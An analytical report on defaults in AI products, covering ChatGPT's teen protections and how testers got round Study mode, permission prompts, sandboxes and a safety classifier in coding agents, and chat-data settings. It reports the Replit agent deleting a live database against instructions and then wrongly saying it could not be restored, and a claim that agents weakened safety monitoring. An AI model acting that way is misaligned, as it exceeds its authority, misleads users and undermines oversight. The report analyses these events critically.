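A teen who gives a false date of birth gets none of the teen protections unless the age prediction model identifies them as a teen. To check whether it would, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts, during and after school hours, on middle-school homework, puberty, locker combinations and needing lifts from their parents. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged this in its answer, but it never moved an account to ChatGPT for Teens.

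This is a failure of coverage, so better content limits would not fix it. It could also mislead parents, who may reasonably assume that the protections are on when they see ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old.

OpenAI told Axios that the system can take up to two weeks to reach a prediction, so a seven-day test doesn't show that the accounts would never have switched. The testers were also adults following a script, and their use may not have resembled a child's. OpenAI added that users get some extra content protections before the system reaches a prediction, though weaker ones than ChatGPT for Teens provides, but the institute saw no sign of them.

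The company says it waits for several signals instead of trusting a single statement. This is sensible up to a point, since a teacher might write "I'm 13" to test a class exercise, but it can also leave more teens unprotected. In a made-up example, 50 of 1,000 accounts registered to adults belong to teens. A quick system might catch 45 of the teens and wrongly flag 95 adults, while a more cautious one might catch 30 teens and wrongly flag 10 adults. The cautious system would leave 15 more teens unprotected but spare 85 adults from having to prove their age.

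Whether it is worse to mistake an adult for a teenager or a teenager for an adult depends partly on who can correct the mistake. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an adult whose account moves to ChatGPT for Teens gets an email and can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document, depending on the country. Some will dislike giving these to an outside company, and adults had already complained that ChatGPT treated them like children when it rerouted their messages. But they at least find out about the mistake. When the system takes a 13-year-old for an adult, nobody tells the parents, and the 13-year-old has no reason to complain. This favours a system that is quicker to treat users as teenagers, at least while the protections leave most of ChatGPT usable.

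OpenAI said in January that it would default to the safer experience when it wasn't confident of someone's age. An account whose user says they are 13 seems a clear case for doing so.

### Study Hours, Quiet Hours and breaks

Study Hours lets parents choose when new chats start in Study mode, which gives hints and questions instead of answers. In practice, ChatGPT puts an "@study" tag at the start of each of the teen's messages. Testers found that deleting the tag once per chat returned them to ordinary ChatGPT, which then completed every assignment they gave it.

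OpenAI told Axios that it had designed Study Hours to be flexible after consulting teens and education experts. On its help page, OpenAI says only that chats start in Study mode, which is accurate. The institute criticises Study Hours for not locking teens into Study mode, but the feature only sets a default. A parent could just as easily mistake that default for a lock.

The test shows how easily a teen can leave Study mode, but not how many do. Deleting one word takes almost no effort, but people often keep defaults that are just as easy to change. A teen who is studying may well leave the word in place, while one with an essay due in 15 minutes has a strong reason to delete it, and that is probably when the parent most wanted Study mode to stay on.

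The new homework reminder had a disappointing result. When Study mode was off, the reminder appeared in 91% of tests and suggested that the teen turn the mode on. If the tester carried on, ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% before the launch. Study mode is still opt-in, even if the offer to turn it on appears at the right moment. ChatGPT also makes declining very easy by offering a "Show me the answer" option.

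Quiet Hours are stricter, because the app shuts down. Testers could get around them only by changing the time zone on the device.

Break reminders should appear after 90 minutes of activity within a three-hour window, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). In nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw two reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than the time a teen spends on ChatGPT. If so, teens who start a new chat for each question will rarely see one, even though reminders are on for all of them.

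### Instagram Teen Accounts

Instagram made a similar change earlier, introducing Teen Accounts with automatic protections in September 2024, as TCU 360's *Scrolling and double-tapping meet their limit* describes. The accounts are private by default and limit who can message a teen and what sensitive content they see. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, while 16- and 17-year-olds can loosen them on their own.

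Meta, which owns Instagram, said in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the built-in restrictions. This is far above the share of teens with parental supervision in 2022, but it is an imperfect measure of whether teens choose to keep default settings, because this age group can't change them without a parent. The figure mostly shows that few teens asked or that few parents agreed. A figure for 16- and 17-year-olds would be more informative. The 97% also excludes children whom Instagram misclassifies as adults.

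It is much less certain that the protections work. In September 2025, former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, academic researchers and child-safety groups published a review called *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*. They tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools and judged that 30 no longer existed or didn't work, nine worked with limitations and eight worked well. Meta called the report misleading and said that teens in these accounts saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. The reviewers were critics of Meta, and a count of tools gives a minor feature the same weight as a major one. Still, the review shows that nearly every young teen could be in a protected account while many of its protections did very little.

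TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teens on Facebook and Instagram.

### What the law requires

Britain's children's code, which the data protection regulator has applied since 2021, covers online services that under-18s are likely to use. It requires high-privacy settings by default unless the company has a compelling reason for a different default. The code is about personal data, so it doesn't cover how a chatbot should answer a teenager in distress.

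The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025, recommend making accounts private by default and turning off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether online platforms comply with the Digital Services Act. A stand-alone chatbot may not count as an online platform.

California's companion-chatbot law comes closest to ChatGPT's case. As passed in 2025, it requires chatbots to have a procedure for referring people of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they aren't talking to a person. The reminder applies to "continuing" interactions, so it's unclear whether a new chat restarts the three hours in long sessions like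 the institute's, which ran across several chats. Because the reminder is required only if the company knows the user is a minor, a company that is slow to conclude that a user is 13 may have fewer duties to that user.

The institute also points to a newer California law that will require advertising and marketing settings to be off for teens in the state. Teens shouldn't be able to turn them on by themselves, even after unlinking from a parent, but ChatGPT's parental controls can't currently lock the settings this way. The institute's testers found personalised adverts switched on by default for new teen accounts, although they saw no adverts on the accounts they checked.

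## Permission prompts and sandboxes in coding agents

ChatGPT's teen protections mostly limit what a model writes, but a coding agent also acts on a computer. It is a language model with tools to read and edit files and run commands. After a developer describes a task, the agent repeatedly takes a step, looks at the result and chooses the next step, sometimes for hours. Unlike bad advice in a chat, which does no harm until someone follows it, a bad command can delete a folder or publish a password before anyone has read it.

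Coding agents mainly rely on two safeguards. A permission prompt pauses the agent so that the user can approve or reject its next action. A sandbox limits in advance which files the agent can change and which internet addresses it can reach, and the computer enforces these limits.

### One task, two safeguards

Suppose Pigeon's scam filter keeps hiding a bank's genuine messages, and a developer called Priya asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent has to read the filter's code, edit two files, download a package the tests need, run the tests and upload the result to Pigeon's shared code.

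With permission prompts, the agent reads the code without asking, then stops for approval before each edit, the download, the tests and the upload. That makes five prompts, and Priya will see several of them again if the first fix fails. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked roughly like this by default until August 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that it needed permission to edit files, run commands or read anything outside the folder where it started.

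A user can veto any step, but the veto is useful only if they can tell what the step will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

With a sandbox, Priya sets the limits once. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which the agent can change files only in the project's folder, and its internet traffic goes through a separate program that allows only approved sites. The agent can therefore edit and test without asking. If the package comes from a site that isn't on the list, Priya gets one prompt. If the package contains a hidden script that tries to send her login keys to an unapproved server, the sandbox blocks the connection, because the limits also apply to every program the agent starts.

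A sandbox needs to limit both internet access and file changes. An agent with unrestricted internet access could send out any secret it can read, and one that could change files anywhere might rewrite the settings that confine it.

A sandbox doesn't prevent damage inside its limits. The agent could wreck the filter's code without a prompt, and Priya would have to restore an earlier version. If she has approved the address of Pigeon's live database, the sandbox won't stop a command that empties it.

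### Where 21 systems start

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined the public documentation of 21 agent systems as of April 2026. They counted 15 that ask for approval while the agent works, 16 that let people limit its tools, files or network access, and 14 that let people write rules for it. They also compared what each system allows by default.

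| Starting position | What the agent can do at first | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anything, until the user restricts it | Aider, which has no sandbox |
| Partly restricted | Common actions, with prompts for riskier ones | Cursor, which edits files automatically but asks before running commands; Claude Code at the time |
| Closed | Very little, until the user allows more | OpenAI's Codex, which starts without network access; Google's Gemini CLI |

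The labels are slightly imprecise. Codex can edit the project's files from the start, even though its default is labeled "closed". Wang and colleagues also list Cursor's Auto-Run mode as an example of an open default, although Cursor's actual default is in their partly restricted group.

Wang and colleagues argue that even closed systems become more open with use. Many permission prompts include an "always allow" button, and each click permanently widens what the agent may do. Priya might allow the test command on Monday, package downloads on Tuesday and every Python command on Wednesday. By the end of the week, her agent would have nearly as much freedom as one that started open. She is unlikely to remove these permissions, because nothing reminds her that they exist. Wang and colleagues found only two systems with good support for narrowing permissions, though they note that Claude Code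 users can do it by editing their settings.

The argument in this part of the paper is based on how the products are designed. The survey counted their features, so it has no data on how many people choose "always allow" or later change their minds. The researchers say they have not yet run any user studies.

The same caution applies to their main claim, that people must stay involved in security decisions. They cite the popularity of approval prompts as evidence that human judgement is more reliable than an AI model's. But companies might also use prompts because prompts are easy to build, or because a user who clicked "approve" shares the blame.

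Agents, as well as users, may change a setting. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

### How people respond to the prompts

Usage data supports the claim about drift. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything in practice, such as those covering every Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

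Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of an Anthropic report, says that new users use it in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this partly as growing trust, but acknowledges that some people may be changing a manual default to the setting they prefer. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among those who remained.

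Experienced users still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same usage records show them interrupting it more often. They seem to have partly replaced approving each step with watching the work and stepping in, which could be better or worse. Someone watching can stop an agent that has misunderstood the task, but will usually be too late to stop a command that takes half a second.

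People who leave the prompts on may not read them. Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to prompts after approving many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the August figure was 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't accept everything it proposes. But they probably reject more plans than prompts because a plan can be unsuitable without being dangerous.

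Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote. Fewer approved sensitive actions this way, but 21% said they often let the agent read passwords or other sensitive files without a close look.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers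 in general. Still, the results make it doubtful that warning people about careless approval would change much.

"Always allow" buttons use a past approval as a guide to what the user will want in future. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against using past approvals this way because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If Priya approves ten downloads because she is tired of being asked, an agent that learns from her clicks will treat those approvals as permission for the eleventh.

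Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing, according to Learn Anthropic's *Claude Code sandboxing*. Users might read the remaining prompts more carefully, especially since most would concern actions outside the sandbox's limits, but the figure doesn't measure whether they do. Claude Code's sandbox was opt-in, and Anthropic described it as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

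### Why this default doesn't stick

People usually keep default settings partly because changing them takes effort. With permission prompts, keeping the default takes more effort, because the user has to click dozens of times a day and can often end the interruptions with one more click. Few people have a reason to change Firefox's cookie blocking, because it is nearly invisible. Users who face frequent prompts are more like the volunteers in Mozilla's breakage study who left after a protection stopped them from logging in.

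*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. That count doesn't show how much riskier automatic approval is, since that depends on how much of all agent work runs that way. Some of these users knew the risk and accepted it because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. This suggests that a very cautious default can lead people to turn off prompts altogether, when a less demanding one might have kept some protection in place.

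### From prompts to a classifier

Anthropic came to a similar conclusion. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* had called the permission prompts "purposefully conservative" and introduced an opt-in alternative. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. It stayed opt-in for large organisations at first. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

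In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without approval. A language-model classifier checks riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts return. Auto mode also ignores the broadest standing rules, which reverses some of the drift.

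Anthropic tested the change on 1,053 paid testers who were working on a coding task and didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is the most direct evidence here of approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

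If these results applied to ordinary use, the old default would have given little protection even to people who kept it. Three-quarters of sessions started with prompts on. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in those sessions, prompts would have stopped only about 10% of dangerous commands across all sessions, assuming those commands were spread evenly. The true figure is probably higher, because the testers were working in a practice environment with none of their own files at stake, and a developer whose company could lose its database has more reason to read the prompts. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, the classifier would catch more than twice as many as those developers.

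The classifier performed worse on real cases. Anthropic had earlier collected 52 examples of its agents overreaching during employees' work, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" code doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

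Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users at the time chose auto mode themselves and may have used it for safer work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate there would look lower even if just as much harm occurred.

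A third test covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models running without any permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

All of these results come from the company that sells the product, which benefits when agents run longer without interruption. There is still little independent evidence on the choice between prompts and classifiers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) compared a third option, letting people write their own rules in advance, with individual approvals and automated review. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Their own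 rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

### Fixed rules and task success

A program can also enforce some rules without relying on a person or a classifier. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested this with agents for airline bookings, in-car assistance and medical records. The agent's instructions contained the full set of rules in every condition. The researchers added guardrails, short checks in ordinary code that reject a forbidden action. For example, the program confirms that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it.

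| Agent and model | Tasks | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Task success, no guardrails | Task success, guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guardrails on, violations of these rules fell to zero. That was certain in advance, because the study counted only violations that the checks could detect, and the checks rejected every one. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as they did without guardrails, which is more informative. The airline agent's improvements could be chance, but those for the other two agents in the table are too large for that. The medical agent's improvement, however, depends on which unguarded version it is compared with. A version with more general tools and no guardrails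 succeeded 64% of the time, which isn't clearly worse than the guarded agent's 67%, though it broke a rule in 39% of tasks.

Hong and colleagues think the guardrails helped because a blocked agent received an error message explaining the problem and could try again. A permission prompt interrupts a person, who may get annoyed and switch it off, whereas these checks interrupt only the agent. If the checks also don't reduce how much work gets completed, an operator has little reason to remove them.

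Such rules are harder to write for coding agents. Hong and colleagues could use code to enforce 74% of the requirements they examined, but the agents they studied had a short list of tools and a narrow job. A coding agent can run almost any command, and whether deleting a folder is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted. A sandbox is the nearest equivalent, because it enforces a few broad limits without judging each command. The customers in Hong and colleagues' experiments were also simulated by language models, so the results don't show how real customers would react to a blocked request.

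### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service for building apps by describing them, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business site SaaStr. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but that he recovered it himself.

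Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from those used by live apps. TechTarget reports that he also blamed the agent's lack of access to the right internal documentation. Richard Bird, a security executive quoted by CPO Magazine, put more of the blame on Replit for launching without such basic controls. Lemkin warned that nobody should trust these agents and that users must know exactly what data an agent can access.

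Wang and colleagues present the deletion as an example of drift, in which permissions build up until a routine task becomes destructive, but Lemkin's account doesn't support that. He writes that the agent had direct access to the live data during development and that he had never imagined the development and live databases were the same. If so, the agent had that access from the start, and the incident is evidence about an open default rather than a restrictive one that users gradually loosened.

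Better documentation might have made the mistake less likely, but the agent could still have deleted the data. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, agents often broke written rules when no program enforced them, and Lemkin's warnings had the same weakness. A permission prompt might have saved the database if Lemkin had read it carefully, though the results from Anthropic's testers are not encouraging.

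Replit's main remedy was to separate development databases from live ones, and Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported that all users would get this change without having to do anything. In the current version, described in Replit's *Development and production*, the option to create a separate live database is already selected when someone first publishes an app, and later work in the editor uses the development copy. Users have much less reason to turn this default off because it doesn't require repeated approvals. Masad also announced a planning-only mode, which lets people discuss changes with the agent without risking live code, but users have to remember to use it.

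## Training, memory and sharing settings for chat data

Settings for chat data are the closest AI counterpart to a browser's tracker blocking. Both control information that people give away without noticing, and the wrong setting causes no visible problem. A company can train its next model on people's chats without interrupting them, whereas developers who use a coding agent soon learn that it has permission settings because the prompts interrupt their work.

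The training setting controls whether the company may use someone's chats to train later models. The memory setting controls whether the assistant can draw on old chats in a new one. Sharing settings control who can open a chat once its owner creates a link, and whether search engines can list it.

An opt-out policy on training, like one on marketing email, makes the protection opt-in because users must act to get it, so the terms are easy to mix up. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out, but says the reverse in a footnote.

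### Where four assistants start

King and colleagues at Stanford examined 28 policies and help pages from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they had to rely on a notice in its chatbot because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training.

The companies' own pages give more recent information for ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms the training default, and its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* covers sharing. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* covers sharing in Claude. Two entries on search engines come from Nolan (2025), *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*.

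| | Do chats train models? | Does it remember across chats? | Can search engines list a shared chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes by default on Free, Plus and Pro (November 2026) | Yes by default (May 2025) | Anyone with the link can open it, and there is no option to make it searchable (June 2026) |
| Claude | The user chooses, but the switch started on for existing users (August 2025) | Policies didn't specify (May 2025) | Anthropic asks them not to (December 2026) |
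| Gemini | Yes by default for adults (May 2025) | Available, default not given (May 2025) | Google removed shared chats from results in 2023, when Gemini was called Bard |
| Meta AI | Yes by default (May 2025) | Available, default not given (May 2025) | Yes (August 2025) |

The Gemini and Meta AI entries are old enough that some may be out of date. King and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether Gemini users could opt out of training. They list an opt-out for Google in their table, but say in the text that they found no clear way to opt out at either Google or Meta.

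Turning off training in ChatGPT does not protect all of a user's conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the choice applies only to new conversations. If someone who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Codex has a separate setting for the extra material it collects from a developer's project. Even an accurate opt-out rate would therefore overstate the share of conversations protected.

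Removing something from ChatGPT's memory can also take several steps. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and that turning memory off leaves old chats in place. If the person turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. Temporary chats create no memories and OpenAI doesn't train on them, but people have to remember to start one.

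OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business and education plans or its API unless the organisation opts in, which is the opposite of its consumer default. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which companies get by default a protection that consumers must ask for. The business default also shows that OpenAI can offer the service with training off, at least to paying customers.

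King and colleagues want the law to require opt-in for everyone. They argue that most people won't change the default, though they base this on general research and did not measure how many people opt out. They also object to the name of OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusing sound selfish.

The companies have a reasonable case for training by default. Microsoft, for example, says that more varied conversations help its assistant understand regional languages and cultural references. People who volunteered their chats would probably be a less varied group. But asking every user to choose could produce a large and varied group if most people are happy to contribute. If far fewer would agree when asked, companies that train by default are collecting chats from many people who would rather have refused.

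### Anthropic's consent screen

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. On August 28, 2025, the company said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would now ask all Free, Pro and Max users to decide whether to allow this. New users would choose during sign-up, and existing users through a pop-up.

The pop-up had a large heading about updated terms and a prominent black "Accept" button. The switch that allowed training was much smaller and already on. *Anthropic users face a new choice* repeats a concern The Verge first raised, that people might quickly click "Accept" without noticing they were agreeing to share data. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms.

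Existing users could put off the decision until October 8, extended from the original date of September 28. After that, they had to decide before they could continue using Claude. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, and Anthropic said it would not use deleted conversations for future training.

The switch also controlled how long Anthropic would keep the chats, which was five years if the person allowed training and 30 days if not. Someone who missed the switch therefore also agreed to five years of storage. A person might be happy to help train a model but not want a company to keep their conversations for five years, and the screen didn't let them choose separately.

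Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, and everyone did have to respond, but the less protective answer was preselected. British broadband companies also preselected an answer in their "unavoidable choice", but theirs was the protective one.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many people left the switch on, and the earlier evidence doesn't support a confident guess. Preselection had a large effect in Alma Economics' imitation shop, but most new broadband customers in Britain rejected the preselected filter. Anthropic could have measured the effect of preselection by showing a random half of its users the same pop-up with the switch off.

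### Shared chats in Google's results

Two exposures in the summer of 2025 involved chats that strangers could read. The companies had used different defaults.

ChatGPT kept shared chats out of search engines unless the owner ticked a box in the sharing window labelled "Make this chat discoverable". The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search* describes a faint line beneath the box that read "Allows it to be shown in web searches." About 4,500 shared chats turned up in Google. Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI removed the option within days of the press coverage.

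Forbes (2025) found that pressing "share" in Grok, which had no such box, created a web address for the chat and made it available to search engines without warning the user. Google listed more than 370,000 Grok chats, some containing medical questions and at least one containing a password.

The Grok total is about 80 times the ChatGPT total, but this doesn't measure the effect of the default. The 370,000 is Google's estimate of how many pages it had listed, whereas the 4,500 is what one search for ChatGPT links found. Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025), from a search-marketing agency, counted more than 100,000 shared ChatGPT chats in the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages. OpenAI also described its option as a short-lived experiment, so people may have had less time to use it.

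ChatGPT also had far more users than Grok, with about 700 million in August 2025. King and colleagues cite an estimate that the six companies they studied held nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. Grok's maker, xAI, wasn't one of the six, so Grok's share can't have been much more than a tenth. Adjusting for the number of users would widen the gap between the two exposures.

A fair comparison would need the total number of shared chats. If ChatGPT users had shared 450,000 chats while the box was available, 4,500 would be 1% of the total, but it would be 45% if they had shared 10,000. Search engines could list every shared Grok chat, though they may not have done so. The opt-in design almost certainly exposed a smaller share of chats, but the published figures don't show how much smaller.

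The ChatGPT case is more useful as evidence about opt-in choices that people misunderstand. The default was protective and turning it off took two deliberate steps, but Willison noted that people had made "extremely private conversations" searchable. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* suggests that many either misunderstood the box or clicked it by accident. Someone sending a chat to a friend might easily think "discoverable" meant that the friend could find it.

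OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that the feature created too many opportunities for accidental sharing, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*. It isn't known how many of the 4,500 chats were shared by accident. Reporters quoted the most embarrassing ones, and some people probably meant to make theirs public.

This default was slippery in Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's sense, because leaving it took one click, which was less effort than understanding the consequences. Better wording might have helped, but warnings don't always work. Horne (2026), in *Ever shared a Claude chat?*, recalls that people using Meta's AI app had posted private chats to a public feed after ignoring or misunderstanding a disclaimer. OpenAI removed the option so that nobody could switch off the protection by mistake, but this also stopped people who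 had a good reason to publish a chat.

### A safeguard that Google couldn't read

In July 2026, shared Claude chats also appeared in Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that at least 200 came up in searches. Anthropic had not offered a "discoverable" option and had tried to keep all shared chats out of search results.

Southern (2026), in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, traced the indexing of Claude chats to two conflicting protections. Each page carried a "noindex" instruction, which tells search engines not to list it. But the site's robots.txt file also told search engines not to open those pages. Google obeyed that rule, so it never read the "noindex" instruction. A search engine can still list the address of a page it hasn't opened if it finds a link to it elsewhere.

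Anthropic told reporters that it had not given search engines a list of shared chats, which suggests that Google found the links because people had posted them publicly. Every shared chat had a "noindex" instruction, which was meant to keep it out of search results even if its link was posted publicly, but the instruction didn't work for the chats that Google listed. Anthropic now advises people to treat any public link as public.

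### How people respond to these settings

Few people seem to look for the settings on their own. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, asked ten computer science students to do tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts in an imitation of ChatGPT. They didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, nobody opened the training or memory settings, which were in the usual menu. In the second, when a message contained personal details, a panel appeared with shortcuts to both settings. Five of the ten used at least one of them.

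Four students turned off training, but only two turned off memory. The others kept it mainly because they found it useful. One student said they would opt out of training, but decided not to after reading a description modelled on OpenAI's. Another opted out, turned off memory and stopped removing personal details from messages, trusting the company not to train on them, so a safeguard can lead people to take less care in other ways.

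Ten students are too few to estimate how many people would opt out. The personal details were also invented, and the panel always came in the second session, when the students already knew the tasks. Still, the increase from none to five suggests that showing people a setting at the right moment does more than leaving it in a menu.

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest figure to an opt-out rate. It reports a survey of 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each person read descriptions of four out of nine privacy controls. Of those who read about the training opt-out, 14% said they had used it for emotional conversations, compared with 46% for deleting a conversation. These are self-reports from people with unusually sensitive chats, so the rate among all users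 may well be lower.

The training opt-out also ranked last of the nine controls for how protected it made people feel. Some people didn't know whether their chats would train only their own chatbot or everyone's. Others hadn't considered that a company might train on their conversations until they read about the option to refuse. Kwesi and colleagues write that the control reduced people's sense of protection, but their statistical model compares each control with the ability to delete a conversation. The opt-out therefore reassured people less than deletion did, but this doesn't show that they would feel safer without it.

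Opting out of training beforehand keeps a chat out of the model, but deleting the chat can't remove it from a model that has already trained on it. If people prefer the control they understand, their preference is a poor guide to which one protects them better. A company that leaves training on and offers a delete button may then reassure its users without giving them much protection.

It is harder to say whether any of these defaults reduces harm. Models can memorise and repeat personal details from their training data, but King and colleagues note that nobody can easily isolate the effect of one person's chats. The effects of a chatbot's memory feature are easier to test because researchers can turn it on for only some users.

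In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a study at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that started with facts from a survey, or one that had no information about them. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice, so a memory default could influence what people later disclose.

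The participants couldn't change the setting, so the trial tests the effects of memory, not how many people would keep it on. Five days is also too short to detect most harms to relationships or wellbeing. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues in which access to past chats had no measurable effect on social and emotional health, but made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.
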